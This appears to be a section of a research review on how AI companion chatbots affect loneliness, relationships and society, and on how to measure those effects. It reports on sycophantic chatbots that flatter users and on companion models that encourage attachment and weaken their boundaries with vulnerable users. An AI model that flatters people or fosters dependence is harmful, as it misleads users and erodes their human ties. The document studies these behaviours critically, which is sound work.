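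Asking for practical help can lead to other kinds of contact. A woman who rings her mother for a recipe may also hear about a cousin's new job, and a colleague who helps with a spreadsheet may ask for a favour the following week. A chatbot can supply the recipe or the formula at any hour, and the user owes nobody a favour, but the user also loses a reason to get in touch. Zhao and colleagues argue that AI can displace human contact in this way even when nobody is using it for company, so the displacement does not require an emotional feedback loop.

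Participants' accounts give this explanation limited support. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% described little or no change. Turning to people instead of AI may therefore be only one of several causes. An exploratory mediation analysis linked the fall in loneliness to more time socialising and greater satisfaction with it. The researchers measured both a week into the break, before the final loneliness survey, so the timing is consistent with these changes reducing loneliness, but they did not randomly assign how much anyone socialised.

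Unequal dropout is a more serious concern. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group, perhaps because the bonus for abstaining was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. If the people who left the one-day group tended to have busier social lives, those who remained would have been lonelier, and the two-week break would have looked more effective than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for dropout, but could adjust only for differences they had measured. Participants also knew how long their break was, and some may have made a special effort to see people.

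Two weeks after the experiment, people who had taken the longer break were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They said they were using AI less, but ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Some may have kept up new social habits after returning to ChatGPT. Only 442 of the original 625 people answered this survey, so dropout could again have affected the result.

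People with older ChatGPT accounts had larger reductions in loneliness, while how much they used it each day made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day.

OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis. The results apply to people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably leaves out some of those who depend on it most. They also do not show what would happen to an isolated person who lost a companion chatbot and had nobody else to ask for help.

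### Apology, disagreement and repair

A man who tells a friend "sorry if you were upset" and gets a cold reply may try again and name what he did wrong. In *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, Scott Compton and Arjun Nagendran call feedback like the friend's reply contingent, because it depends on what the person has said or done. If a chatbot praises both apologies equally, he can't learn the difference between them from its praise.

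Compton and Nagendran object to approval that never varies, not to warmth itself. Constant approval makes deserved praise less informative, so a user who has handled a disagreement well may not learn what worked. They expect it to affect adolescents most, who are still learning to manage conflict, cope with rejection and repair friendships.

Compton and Nagendran propose this without presenting new data. Existing experiments have had mixed results. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single conversation with sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider their own role in a conflict. In an additional study of 1,099 people, however, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot did. Neither the earlier research nor the additional study measured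 whether people become worse at apologising.

The argument also depends on whether a chatbot's approval replaces other people's reactions or adds to them. A teenager who shows a chatbot her apology and then sends it will still find out how her friend takes it. But she would not learn from her friend's reaction if the chatbot convinced her that she had nothing to apologise for, or that the reaction was unreasonable. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports researchers' warning that always-agreeable support could weaken human connection if it replaces real relationships.

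Researchers could test the proposal by randomly assigning pairs of teenage friends to use either an agreeable chatbot or a tactfully frank one for a school term, then recording each pair discussing a real disagreement. Observers who did not know which chatbot the friends had used could count apologies, interruptions and attempts to make up.

### Practising for real conversations

Chatbots can also give the specific feedback that constant approval leaves out. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues asked 968 American adults to comfort an AI playing someone with a problem, such as losing a job or a parent. Each participant had three short conversations. Between conversations, participants received personal feedback from an AI coach, watched brief training videos, did both, or did neither.

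The coach encouraged people to ask questions, acknowledge feelings, show that they had understood, and avoid giving unrequested advice. Coaching raised overall scores by 0.98 standard deviations, and the videos raised them by 0.55. About 22% of coached participants improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 3% of those without training. Many people seem to need such feedback, since 87% said after their conversations that they had shown a good deal of understanding, but an AI model's scores of their messages supported this in only 9% of cases.

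The scores may exaggerate the benefit, because GPT-4o did both the coaching and the scoring, using the same principles. To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues asked other people to compare pairs of conversations, and they also tended to prefer the higher-scoring one. The researchers estimate that an observer would prefer a coached participant's later conversation about two-thirds of the time, though their statistical model implies about 58%. They tested participants immediately after training and only with an AI partner, so the results do not show whether participants' friends or family would notice a difference.

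Two smaller studies tested whether practice with AI carries over to conversations with people. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues studied 30 autistic people who had difficulty responding with empathy. Half used a program called Noora, which asked them to respond to ten statements a day, five days a week, for four weeks, and gave feedback on each response. The other half waited. The Noora group's scores in a video call with a member of the research team rose by an average of 38%, according to Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism*, while the waiting group's barely changed.

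Like the exercises, the call included remarks that invited empathy, so it was an easier test than an ordinary conversation. A technical fault also forced the team to replace the first ten people assigned to Noora, which weakened the random assignment. Noora also differs from a companion chatbot. Koegel said in PsyPost's *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication* that it was not designed as a "friend" replacement and does not hold open-ended conversations.

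*Rehearsal* (2023) tested whether practising with a simulated opponent changes how people argue. Forty people studied a video and a list of strategies for resolving conflict, and half of them also practised with the simulated opponent. All 40 then argued by text with a researcher who did not know which group they were in. Those who had practised used about twice as many cooperative strategies and 67% fewer competitive ones, but did no better on a quiz about the strategies.

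When the researchers simply told GPT-4 to play someone in a conflict, it gave in too quickly to be a good opponent, even if the user had offered no solution. They had to add steps to judge whether each message would calm or worsen the argument, so that the opponent softened only in response to calming messages. This is close to the contingent feedback that Compton and Nagendran want.

Some of the benefit may come from practice rather than from AI. In the pilot study *FaciliTrain* (2026), people learning to lead group discussions learned techniques about equally well whether they had AI feedback or practised on their own. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025), some participants wanted an AI that would frustrate them as a real manager might. Six others rejected rehearsal with AI altogether, and participants doubted that it could prepare them for the unpredictability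 of a real negotiation.

Practicing a conversation with a chatbot can help a relationship only if the real conversation follows. People in Ibrahim and colleagues' third study felt less need to discuss a problem further after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Someone who rehearses a difficult phone call with an agreeable chatbot might therefore feel the matter is settled and never make the call.

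## Can individual effects add up to harm to society?

When someone uses a chatbot to resolve a problem instead of calling a friend, the friend also loses a conversation. Small losses like this could add up to harm to society, but nobody has yet shown that they do. Trials have measured people who used a chatbot or gave one up, but not their friends and families. Even a real effect on users could be too small to detect in national statistics.

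### From a small effect to a social one

A small individual harm becomes a social one if it reaches many people, lasts, spreads to people who don't use chatbots, and is not outweighed by benefits. A simple sum combines these conditions, with benefits counted as positive and harms as negative:

Net social effect = (users × lasting effect on each) + (other people affected × effect on each)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million users each make one fewer call a week, and that each missed call lowers the well-being of both the caller and the friend by 1 point. If the chatbot also comforts each user enough to add 3 points, users gain a net 2 million points and their friends lose 1 million. The total is positive, but the friends are worse off and get nothing in return, so the result would still be questionable under the test of fair distribution.

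The evidence is best on how many people use chatbots this way. A third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or social interaction within a year. There is less evidence on how long the effects last. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for two weeks were still less lonely two weeks later. By then they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group, although they had not at the end of the break. But the experiment covered only a month, which is short compared with how long a friendship can last.

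Claims about effects on non-users rest mostly on theory. Some participants in that experiment asked relatives and colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The relatives may have enjoyed being useful and the colleagues may have resented the interruption, but nobody asked them how they felt. The experiment also removed AI from scattered individuals while everyone around them kept it. If a whole office gave it up, more people would want help and fewer might have time to give it, so the effect on a group cannot be estimated simply by multiplying the results for one person.

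Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, argue that habits people form with chatbots spread to others through later conversations. For instance, a man who gets used to instant agreement might become impatient with his wife, who might then be shorter with her colleagues. *Detecting “Ripples” of AI-Human Interaction* calls such effects "social ripples". It draws on comments about three social media cases, in which people discussed their own experiences with AI, those of someone close to them, or those of a stranger. Such comments can show that people worry about a partner's attachment to an AI, but not that any relationship has changed.

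### A calculation for the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has about 55 million adults, and 4% of respondents in the AI Security Institute's survey reported daily emotional or social use of AI. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the number needed to harm was 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to political conversations with a cold one. "Harm" meant wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Combining these figures gives

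55,000,000 × 0.04 ÷ 11 = 200,000 people.

The survey had only 2,028 respondents, so from sampling error alone the figure could be anywhere from about 160,000 to 240,000. Applying the trial's results to the whole country creates larger problems.

The number needed to harm of 11 comes from an extreme comparison, in which both the chatbot's manner and the topic changed. Without ChatGPT, a woman who confides in it every night might talk to her sister or watch television rather than debate government policy with an unfriendly chatbot. If only the chatbot's manner changed, the number needed to harm would be 23 and the total would fall to about 96,000. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it did not measure the most important difference, between using a chatbot and not using one.

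The pattern is also not a diagnosis, since even slight changes in wanting and liking counted towards it. The participants joined a study and talked for five to ten minutes each weekday, while daily users chose their chatbot and can talk to it for hours. Some daily users may be more vulnerable than the participants. Others may have used a chatbot for years without trouble, since people who disliked it will often have stopped. The calculation also leaves out everyone who uses AI for support less than daily. These errors could make the estimate too high or too low, so 200,000 is neither an upper nor a lower limit. The calculation shows only that an effect on one user in 11 would be a major public issue if it applied to ordinary use.

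An average effect too small for anyone to notice could also matter at this scale. The trial's confidence interval for emotional health included a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in either direction between warm and cold chatbots. If emotional health among the 2.2 million daily users follows a bell curve and the lowest 5% have serious difficulties, a drop of 0.05 standard deviations for everyone would raise that share to about 5.5%, or about 12,000 more people. The interval is equally compatible with a similar number of people being better off.

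### Could AI companions deepen inequality?

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, *Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) argues that the average effect is the wrong thing to ask about. As described in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), the paper says that people with strong families and friendships tend to use an AI companion as a supplement, for example to rehearse a hard conversation or to cope until a friend is free. People who are isolated or cannot get mental health care are more likely to use it as a substitute.

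Substitution could then reinforce itself. Someone who talks mainly to a companion gets less practice with people and may lose some of the skills that friendships require, a loss the researchers call "social deskilling". New friendships become harder to form, and the companion becomes more important. The researchers also borrow a model from safety science in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection coincide. For example, an isolated teenager might have no friend who notices a problem, use an app with no crisis procedure and live in a country with no rules for such apps. The paper organises existing evidence and does not test this account with new data.

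The idea has a precedent in research on the early internet. According to SmarterArticles, a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut reported in 1998 that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. By 2002 those effects had largely disappeared in the same households. In a second sample, though, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and those with less support. Kraut's team called this pattern "rich get richer". The comparison with AI companions is imperfect because a lonely person in a 1990s chat room was talking to other people.

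An average may not show a change in inequality. Suppose isolated people score 60 for loneliness and connected people score 40, and the groups are the same size. If AI companions raise the isolated group's score by 2 points and lower the connected group's by 2, the average stays at 50 while the gap grows from 20 points to 24. The gap can also grow when everyone benefits, if connected people benefit more.

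The opposite prediction is plausible. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) contrasts the rich-get-richer view with "relational compensation", in which unmet social needs make people more open to an AI companion. If compensation works, companions should help isolated people most and narrow the gap. The survey of older adults in Guangzhou by Chen and colleagues fits that prediction. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), however, cites research in which AI companions improved the well-being of people with moderate social networks.

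The Character.AI survey suggests how both views could be partly right. Its results for intense use among people with small social networks are consistent with compensation. But people with small networks were also more likely to use the chatbot mainly for companionship, which was associated with lower well-being regardless of network size. The survey could not show whether companionship use caused the lower well-being. If it did, inequality could grow because isolated people more often use chatbots this way, even if such use affects everyone equally.

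### Scarce alternatives

In *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026) apply two sociological theories that help explain why the people who gain most from a chatbot might also be the most exposed to harm.

According to resource substitution theory, a resource benefits people more when they have fewer alternatives to it. Teenagers in remote Arctic communities, for example, face geographic and cultural barriers to talking with others, and some valued a chatbot "built like a friend" because it made them less lonely. A teenager with a dozen classmates nearby would probably gain less from it. The theory also draws attention to the reasons some groups have so few alternatives, such as distance or discrimination.

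Power-dependence theory defines one party's power over another as the other's dependence on it, which rises as the other has fewer places to get what the first provides. For example, a woman who wants to stay at home can easily refuse a friend's invitation to a concert if she has many friends, but she may go if this is her only friend, to avoid losing the friendship. Similarly, a Replika user with nobody else to talk to may keep using the app despite being hurt by it. Some users have said that they valued its support more because they had no human to rely on.

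The theories are compatible because the same shortage of alternatives can make a chatbot both valuable to someone and hard for them to leave. A company that raises the chatbot's price or changes its personality then has the most power over its loneliest customers. Campos-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether disadvantaged groups benefit more, as resource substitution theory predicts. Nobody has established how few alternatives are too few, either.

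### Private comfort and collective feeling

People have often responded to disasters and hardship by grieving or getting angry together. Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research and Google DeepMind, argue that these shared emotions hold communities together and create pressure for action. If people take their distress to a chatbot instead, each may feel better while the pressure for action weakens.

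Whether private comfort from a chatbot weakens collective action depends on what the chatbot says and on what people would have done without it. For example, forty tenants with damp flats who complain to their neighbours will soon find out that they share a problem and a landlord, and some of them may organise. Complaining to a chatbot instead may leave them calmer but convinced that they are just unlucky. However, the chatbot could just as easily suggest asking the neighbours, find a tenants' association and draft a complaint letter. Comfort could also help people act, since someone who is exhausted or depressed seldom has the energy to campaign.

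The paper also claims that people may flatten their emotional expression to suit a chatbot's agreeable manner, and that systems that provoke strong feelings to hold attention could make public life more anxious and hostile. Both could be true of different products, but together they fit almost any outcome, so researchers would need to specify in advance which product should have which effect.

For these collective effects, the paper relies on a 2009 review of how people share emotions, a 2015 book about emotion and politics on social media, and a 2018 article on "post-truth" politics. All three predate ChatGPT. They can support the claim that shared emotion matters to public life, but not the claim that chatbots are changing it.

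Studies of individual conversations offer a little indirect evidence about effects on society. Heffner and colleagues found that when users discussed painful topics with GPT-4, their tone moved towards its more positive tone, and companion apps mirrored anger only weakly. These results fit better with chatbots flattening users' emotions than with inflaming them, although OpenAI has said that its sycophantic GPT-4o update fuelled users' anger. None of this research measured protests, voting or public mood, and a person who calms down while talking to a chatbot may still be angry at a meeting the next day.

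Companions could also affect public life if governments use them as a substitute for other action. In Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, Professor Sparrow warns that offering companions to older people in place of policy reform "lets governments off the hook". This harm could occur even if companions made no one more dependent or less sociable, for example if a council bought them and cut its visiting service. The warning is an argument about incentives, so evidence for it would have to come from budgets and services, not from loneliness scores.

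### Why the harm might not materialise

The strongest reason to doubt that individual effects add up to social harm is that chatbots reach people whom other help does not. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 Stanford study of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month, 90% of whom reported loneliness. Thirty of them said, without being asked, that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of those accounts are accurate, the benefit would outweigh the harm of making a great many evenings with friends slightly less satisfying. However, the students judged the effect themselves, and the study left out anyone who stopped using Replika within a month.

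People who defend AI companions often say their alternatives are worse. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments, found that the most thoughtful defences came from people who described relationships they felt unable to leave safely, a lifetime of exclusion as a neurodivergent person, or isolation after migrating. The study could not verify their circumstances. But for someone in such a position, comparing an AI companion with supportive friends is irrelevant.

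In their scoping review, Li and colleagues judge the benefits of therapeutic chatbots to be better established than the long-term effects of open-ended companions. A society could therefore gain from one kind of emotional use while losing from another, and a single total for all chatbots would hide both effects.

The people who support users may also adapt. Families might agree on when to put the chatbot away, as many have done with phones at dinner. Friends and relatives who no longer take three distressed calls a night may have more patience for one. The effects might also fade, as the early harms in Kraut's first sample did. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small difference in social satisfaction between users of sycophantic and neutral chatbots, and nobody knows whether it would grow over a year or disappear once the novelty wore off.

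### Evidence from whole populations

Surveys of whole populations mostly record how many people use chatbots and for what. *Most Singaporeans Turn To AI Chatbots For Tasks, Not Friendship* (Bernama, 2026) reports that more than 60% of respondents to a survey by Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies said they used AI chatbots. Reported uses included looking for information, reviews or recommendations (81.2%) and getting help with school or work (61%). The survey suggests that in-person friendships remain resilient, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in social life. However, a single survey cannot show whether those friendships would have been stronger without chatbots. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that practical use might also reduce social contact.

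National loneliness figures would be a poor test of whether chatbots harm society. Suppose that daily emotional use of chatbots made 4% of adults lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations and affected nobody else. The national average would rise by 0.004 standard deviations, and researchers would need to survey about a million people in each of two years to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A stable average would not show that chatbots are harmless. A rise could also have other causes, such as housing costs, an ageing population or changes in how people work.

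An effect that spread to non-users would be larger and easier to find, but researchers would have to look for it among users' partners, friends and colleagues. Li and colleagues warn that vulnerable users may be harmed before anyone has estimated the effects across the population.

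## How can the social sustainability of a chatbot be measured?

Researchers can look for a chatbot's social effects in single replies, whole conversations, users over time, or the communities that users live in. National loneliness figures change too slowly, and for too many reasons, to show the effect of one chatbot. Developers can score replies quickly and cheaply before release, but the four tests of social sustainability (human ties, users' own capacities, fair distribution and durable support) concern people's lives over months. Scores for replies and conversations can therefore help identify possible problems, but only measures of users and communities can show whether a chatbot passes the tests.

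### Scoring single replies

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) introduced a benchmark, or standard test, of how language models respond to people who treat them as companions. The team used 53 detailed accounts posted on Reddit to list behaviours such as naming the chatbot, confiding loneliness or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote four messages apiece for each of 31 behaviours. The team discarded one model's four messages for one behaviour because they were poor, which left 368 messages.

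Another AI model, Qwen-3, rates several traits of the reply to each message as low, medium or high. Four traits reinforce companionship: uncritical agreement, human-like expressions of feeling, attempts to prolong the conversation, and claims that AI is better than human company. Four others maintain boundaries: refusing a human role, stating the chatbot's limits as a program, stating that it cannot replace a professional, and directing the user to other people. A reply can have traits of both kinds or neither.

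Kaffee and colleagues tested four models available in 2025. All four reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most strongly and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist taking on a human role when users expressed love or friendship, but among the least likely to maintain boundaries when they described grief, loneliness or mental illness. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. This conclusion fits Claude better than OpenAI's o3-mini, which maintained boundaries relatively often with vulnerable users.

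The benchmark uses one AI judge to assess single replies to machine-written messages. It cannot show how a conversation develops or what happens to a user afterwards. Longer replies also tend to receive more labels of every kind, so a developer could change a model's scores to some extent by changing the length of its replies.

A later study, *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), applied INTIMA's measures with a panel of three AI judges. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.57% of cases, compared with the 22% expected if they had chosen at random among three ratings. This figure excludes cases in which two judges outvoted the third, so it doesn't show how often all three agreed. Even when AI judges agree, they may be making the same mistake.

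A reply can also tell users what they feel before they have worked it out. Kim (2026), in *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*, defines the Interpretive Override Score as the share of turns in which a system interprets the user's emotion first. Suppose a chatbot takes 25 turns in a conversation, and in 8 of them it writes something like "you sound angry with your sister" before the user has named a feeling. Its score is

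8 ÷ 25 = 0.32, or 32%.

Kim reports a fall from 32.4% to 14.1% after adding safeguards, but only in a computer simulation. In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* (2026), Kim adds that the simulated system left about 70% of decisions to the user. Kim regards this as respect for the user, though a real person who is upset might soon tire of confirming or correcting a chatbot. Kim planned a study with 48 people but had not yet run it.

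The two essays also define the score differently. *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* describes it as how often a system contradicts what users say they feel. Suppose the user in the example said she was hurt, not angry, in response to only two of the eight turns in which the chatbot named anger. Under this definition, the chatbot contradicted her in 2 of its 25 turns, so its score would be 8% instead of 32%. Researchers can compare two chatbots' scores only if they used the same definition for both.

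Neither definition covers reflective summaries, the most common chatbot behaviour in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. A summary can tidy the user's words without naming a new emotion. Kim points to research suggesting that searching for the right word helps people manage a feeling. Kim suspects that a polished summary ends this search early, a possible effect that no existing score measures.

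### Classifying whole conversations

Automated classifiers can look for emotional signs in far more conversations than people could read. Phang and colleagues used 25 classifiers on ChatGPT conversations. Each is a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure, such as whether a message from the chatbot contains a pet name. Five broad classifiers check a conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. Twenty narrower ones check for details, but each runs only if a related broad classifier has found something. This saves computing power, but if the broad classifiers miss something, the narrower ones that would have found the details don't run.

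The classifiers are more likely to flag long conversations by mistake. When they check messages one at a time, one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages at random, it will flag about 10% of conversations with 10 messages and 63% of those with 100. People who write more will then appear more emotional even if they are not. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this.

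When a problem is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations show dependence, and that a classifier is right 95% of the time whether or not dependence is present. It will correctly flag 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 16% of the flagged conversations will show dependence, so a company that acted on every flag would mostly interrupt users who were not dependent.

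Researchers can estimate a classifier's errors by comparing its labels with human ones. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), researchers labelled 194 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan by hand. A classifier that sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal matters agreed with them 88% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, about 33% judging by the published figures. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

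kappa = (0.88 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.82

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The topic of a conversation is probably easier to label than the feelings in it. Most of the expressive conversations in this sample combined a disclosure with a practical request, and few were purely emotional. Phang and colleagues checked their emotional classifiers on a small set of internal examples. They also found that, among about 400 users, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often.

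People often disagree about what a message expresses, and *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* (2026) explains why a model's confidence in a label does not resolve that disagreement. Suppose 60% of readers would call a message sad and 40% would call it angry. A classifier might be 94% confident that "sad" is the most popular label, and be right, but this would not show what the writer felt. Asking only a few readers also understates the disagreement. Two readers picked at random would disagree 48% of the time, but an estimate calculated from only three readers' labels would average 32%.

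Measures of emotional trajectory follow such scores over time. Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each heavy user's daily conversations that triggered a classifier, then fitted a straight line to those shares. A user whose share rose steadily from 10% on day 1 to 36% on day 14 would have a slope of 2 percentage points a day. Most users' shares stayed flat or fell, but a small group's rose. A rising share may identify someone worth checking on, though a bereavement could cause the rise as easily as the chatbot could.

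*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI companion's estimates of users' feelings with the users' own ratings. Nineteen people used the companion for 14 days and rated their feelings before and after guidance, across 1,093 sessions. The estimates were closer to users' ratings for valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels) than for arousal (how calm or agitated the person is). Participants' sense of being understood was only weakly related to the accuracy of the estimates. A company therefore cannot treat users' reports of feeling understood as evidence that its emotional tracking works.

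### Questionnaires for users

Questionnaires can measure changes that don't appear in a company's logs, including changes in people who have stopped using the product. Fang and colleagues used questionnaires on loneliness, ties to other people and emotional dependence.

The short UCLA Loneliness Scale has eight questions, each scored from 1 to 4, and a higher average means more loneliness. For positively worded questions, researchers reverse the score, so a 4 becomes a 1. Someone with final scores of 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 would average 2.25, close to the average of 2.22 at the start of the trial.

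The Lubben Social Network Scale has six questions about a person's contact with family and friends and the support available from them. Each answer is scored from 0 to 5, and a higher average means stronger ties. A one-point drop on one question lowers the average by only 0.17, so researchers should also examine the answers separately. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes's survey of regular companion users, reports a reliability of 0.83 out of 1 for the scale. This means its questions tend to produce consistent answers, but it doesn't show that the scale can detect a chatbot's effect.

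To measure dependence, Fang and colleagues reworded the "craving" questions from the Affective Dependence Scale, which concerns dependence on people, to refer to a chatbot. The questions cover distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. Answers run from 1 to 5, and a higher average means more dependence. The rewording matters because evidence that a scale works for relationships between people does not automatically apply to relationships with software.

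After one week of use, participants in the trial had an average dependence score of 1.45, near the bottom of the scale. The average can be low even when a few people are strongly dependent, so it would be useful to also report the share of people who score above a high threshold.

All three questionnaires rely on participants describing themselves honestly and on enough of them staying in the study. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, but only 981 completed the trial. If the people who became most dependent or most bored were more likely to leave, the final scores would not represent everyone who started.

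### What users can do without the chatbot, and how use ends

A person can feel better after every conversation with a chatbot and still become less able to cope alone. In *Beyond Feeling Better*, Wang, Young and colleagues (2026) propose "capability-sustaining emotional dialogue", which judges a chatbot by what users can do outside their conversations with it. They reviewed the titles and abstracts of 91 papers on emotional chatbots and found none that measured users' capabilities or followed users over the long term, though some of the full papers may have done so.

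Their approach has six commitments:

1. Empathic reception: understand the user's feelings accurately.
2. Support effectiveness: help with the user's immediate needs.
3. Resilience activation: help the user practise ways of coping that work outside the conversation.
4. Autonomy preservation: leave goals and final decisions to the user.
5. Social connectedness maintenance: treat the chatbot as one source of support among several.
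6. Transition and termination safety: plan for changes to the product and for the end of use.

Wang and colleagues would evaluate these commitments in single replies, in conversations, over months and when use ends. They suggest measuring reliance by counting the occasions on which a user tries to manage a difficult feeling:

Reliance = occasions taken to the chatbot ÷ all occasions

If a woman has ten such occasions in a week and takes six to the chatbot, handles three alone and brings one to a friend, her reliance on the chatbot is 0.6. This figure does not measure harm, because she may have chosen the chatbot freely and be coping better than before. Wang and colleagues would interpret it alongside her abilities and her access to human support.

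One proposed measure of autonomy scores each important decision as 1 if the user wanted the advice, set the goal and evaluated the answer, and 0 otherwise. For social connectedness, the proposed measure subtracts the user's feeling of connection at the start from the feeling at the end, so a negative result means a loss. Researchers would need diaries or repeated surveys to collect this data, which could intrude on users' private lives.

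The end of use includes a change of model or personality, a new restriction and a complete shutdown. Wang and colleagues combine three outcomes:

Ending score = −(*a* × separation distress + *b* × fixing cycles − *c* × transfer of support)

"Fixing cycles" are repeated attempts to get the old companion back, and "transfer" means the user finds support elsewhere. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* express how much each outcome matters. Suppose all three weights are 1 and each outcome is rated from 0 to 10. A sudden shutdown might produce 7 for distress, 4 for fixing cycles and 2 for transfer, which gives −9. A shutdown with a month's notice and help finding other support might produce 4, 2 and 6, which gives 0. These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues cite research in which advance warning reduced people's reactions to a loss.

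A useless chatbot could score well on the distress and fixing parts of the ending score because users would not grieve its loss. Evaluators should therefore compare endings only among chatbots that have given users similar benefits.

### Flourishing Metrics and Return on Flourishing

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes a broader set of measures for AI in general. Its Flourishing Metrics cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They combine surveys with records such as rates of volunteering or waiting times for mental health care.

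Return on Flourishing then compares the gain with the resources spent:

Return on Flourishing = change in flourishing ÷ cost

Suppose a chatbot service for 1,000 people costs £50,000, and their average flourishing score rises by 3 points in a year. That is a total gain of 3,000 points, or 0.06 points per pound. If similar people without the chatbot gained 1 point over the same year, only 2 points per person would be due to the service, and the return would be 0.04 points per pound. Ruan and colleagues call for this kind of comparison with non-users, but their expanded formula only subtracts the earlier score from the later one.

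A good average could also conceal serious harm. The same 2-point average benefit would result if 900 people gained 3 points each and 100 lost 7 each. Besides a good average, Ruan and colleagues require that no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, that no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, that the result holds under reasonable changes in weights and methods, and that the service does at least as well as feasible alternatives. These safeguards are more useful for judging social sustainability than the ratio, which a company could double by halving its costs without improving anyone's life.

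Ruan and colleagues also explain why a loneliness score is not enough. A user may feel no lonelier while spending fewer hours with family, having fewer people to call when ill, or becoming less close to the friends who remain. Their framework has not yet been tested in a field trial, and they do not consider it ready to use as a training goal for AI systems.

### Linking chatbot use to community life

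A community loses something when its members stop helping one another, even if each of them feels fine. Researchers could measure support by asking users how many people would help them in an emergency, and by asking the users' friends how often the users had helped them. The friends' answers would capture effects on people who may never have used the chatbot. Ruan and colleagues suggest measuring participation through volunteering, civic activity and membership of community groups. To measure inequality, researchers could compare changes in these indicators between isolated and well-connected people, or between people who can get human care and those who cannot.

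*Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* (Babu, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) proposes further indicators, including tolerance of conflict, mutual responsiveness and an "off-platform social-contact ratio". It doesn't give a formula for the ratio. If the ratio meant hours with people divided by hours with the chatbot, it could rise even when someone spent less time with people. For example, it would double from 2 to 4 for someone who went from 10 hours with people and 5 with a chatbot to 8 and 2. Reporting both numbers of hours separately avoids this problem.

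Public records are also hard to interpret. More visits to a counselling service could mean that distress has risen or that a chatbot has persuaded people to seek help. Comparing towns with high and low chatbot use would not show which explanation is right, because the towns may also differ in age, income and housing.

A staggered rollout would provide better evidence. A university could offer a chatbot to 20 randomly chosen student halls in September and to another 20 the following year, then compare friendships and club attendance between the two groups. Because whole halls would get the chatbot together, the comparison would include effects on residents who never used it. However, students in the same hall resemble one another, so each adds less information. With 50 students per hall and a modest correlation of 0.02 between hallmates, 2,000 students would provide about as much information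 as 1,000 unrelated people. Students could also use other chatbots, so the trial would test the effect of the university's offer rather than of AI as a whole.

### Comparing the measures

The ease-of-gaming ratings in this table are judgements based on how each measure works. Gaming a measure means improving its score without improving what the score is supposed to represent.

| Measure | Validation | Timescale | Ease of gaming |
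|---|---|---|---|
| INTIMA | AI judges; no evidence yet that scores predict users' well-being | One reply | High: add stock reminders that the chatbot is a program |
| Interpretive Override Score | Simulation only | One conversation | High: never name a feeling |
| Emotional classifiers | Small internal check and some agreement with surveys | Conversations to months | Moderate: train the chatbot to avoid phrases that set them off |
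| UCLA and Lubben scales | Well established for people in general | Weeks to years | Low, if independent researchers also follow people who leave |
| Reworded dependence scale | Original concerns dependence on people | Weeks to months | Moderate: survey only satisfied users |
| Capability-sustaining dialogue | Proposed measures, not yet tested together | One reply to after use ends | Moderate: choose favourable weights or thresholds |
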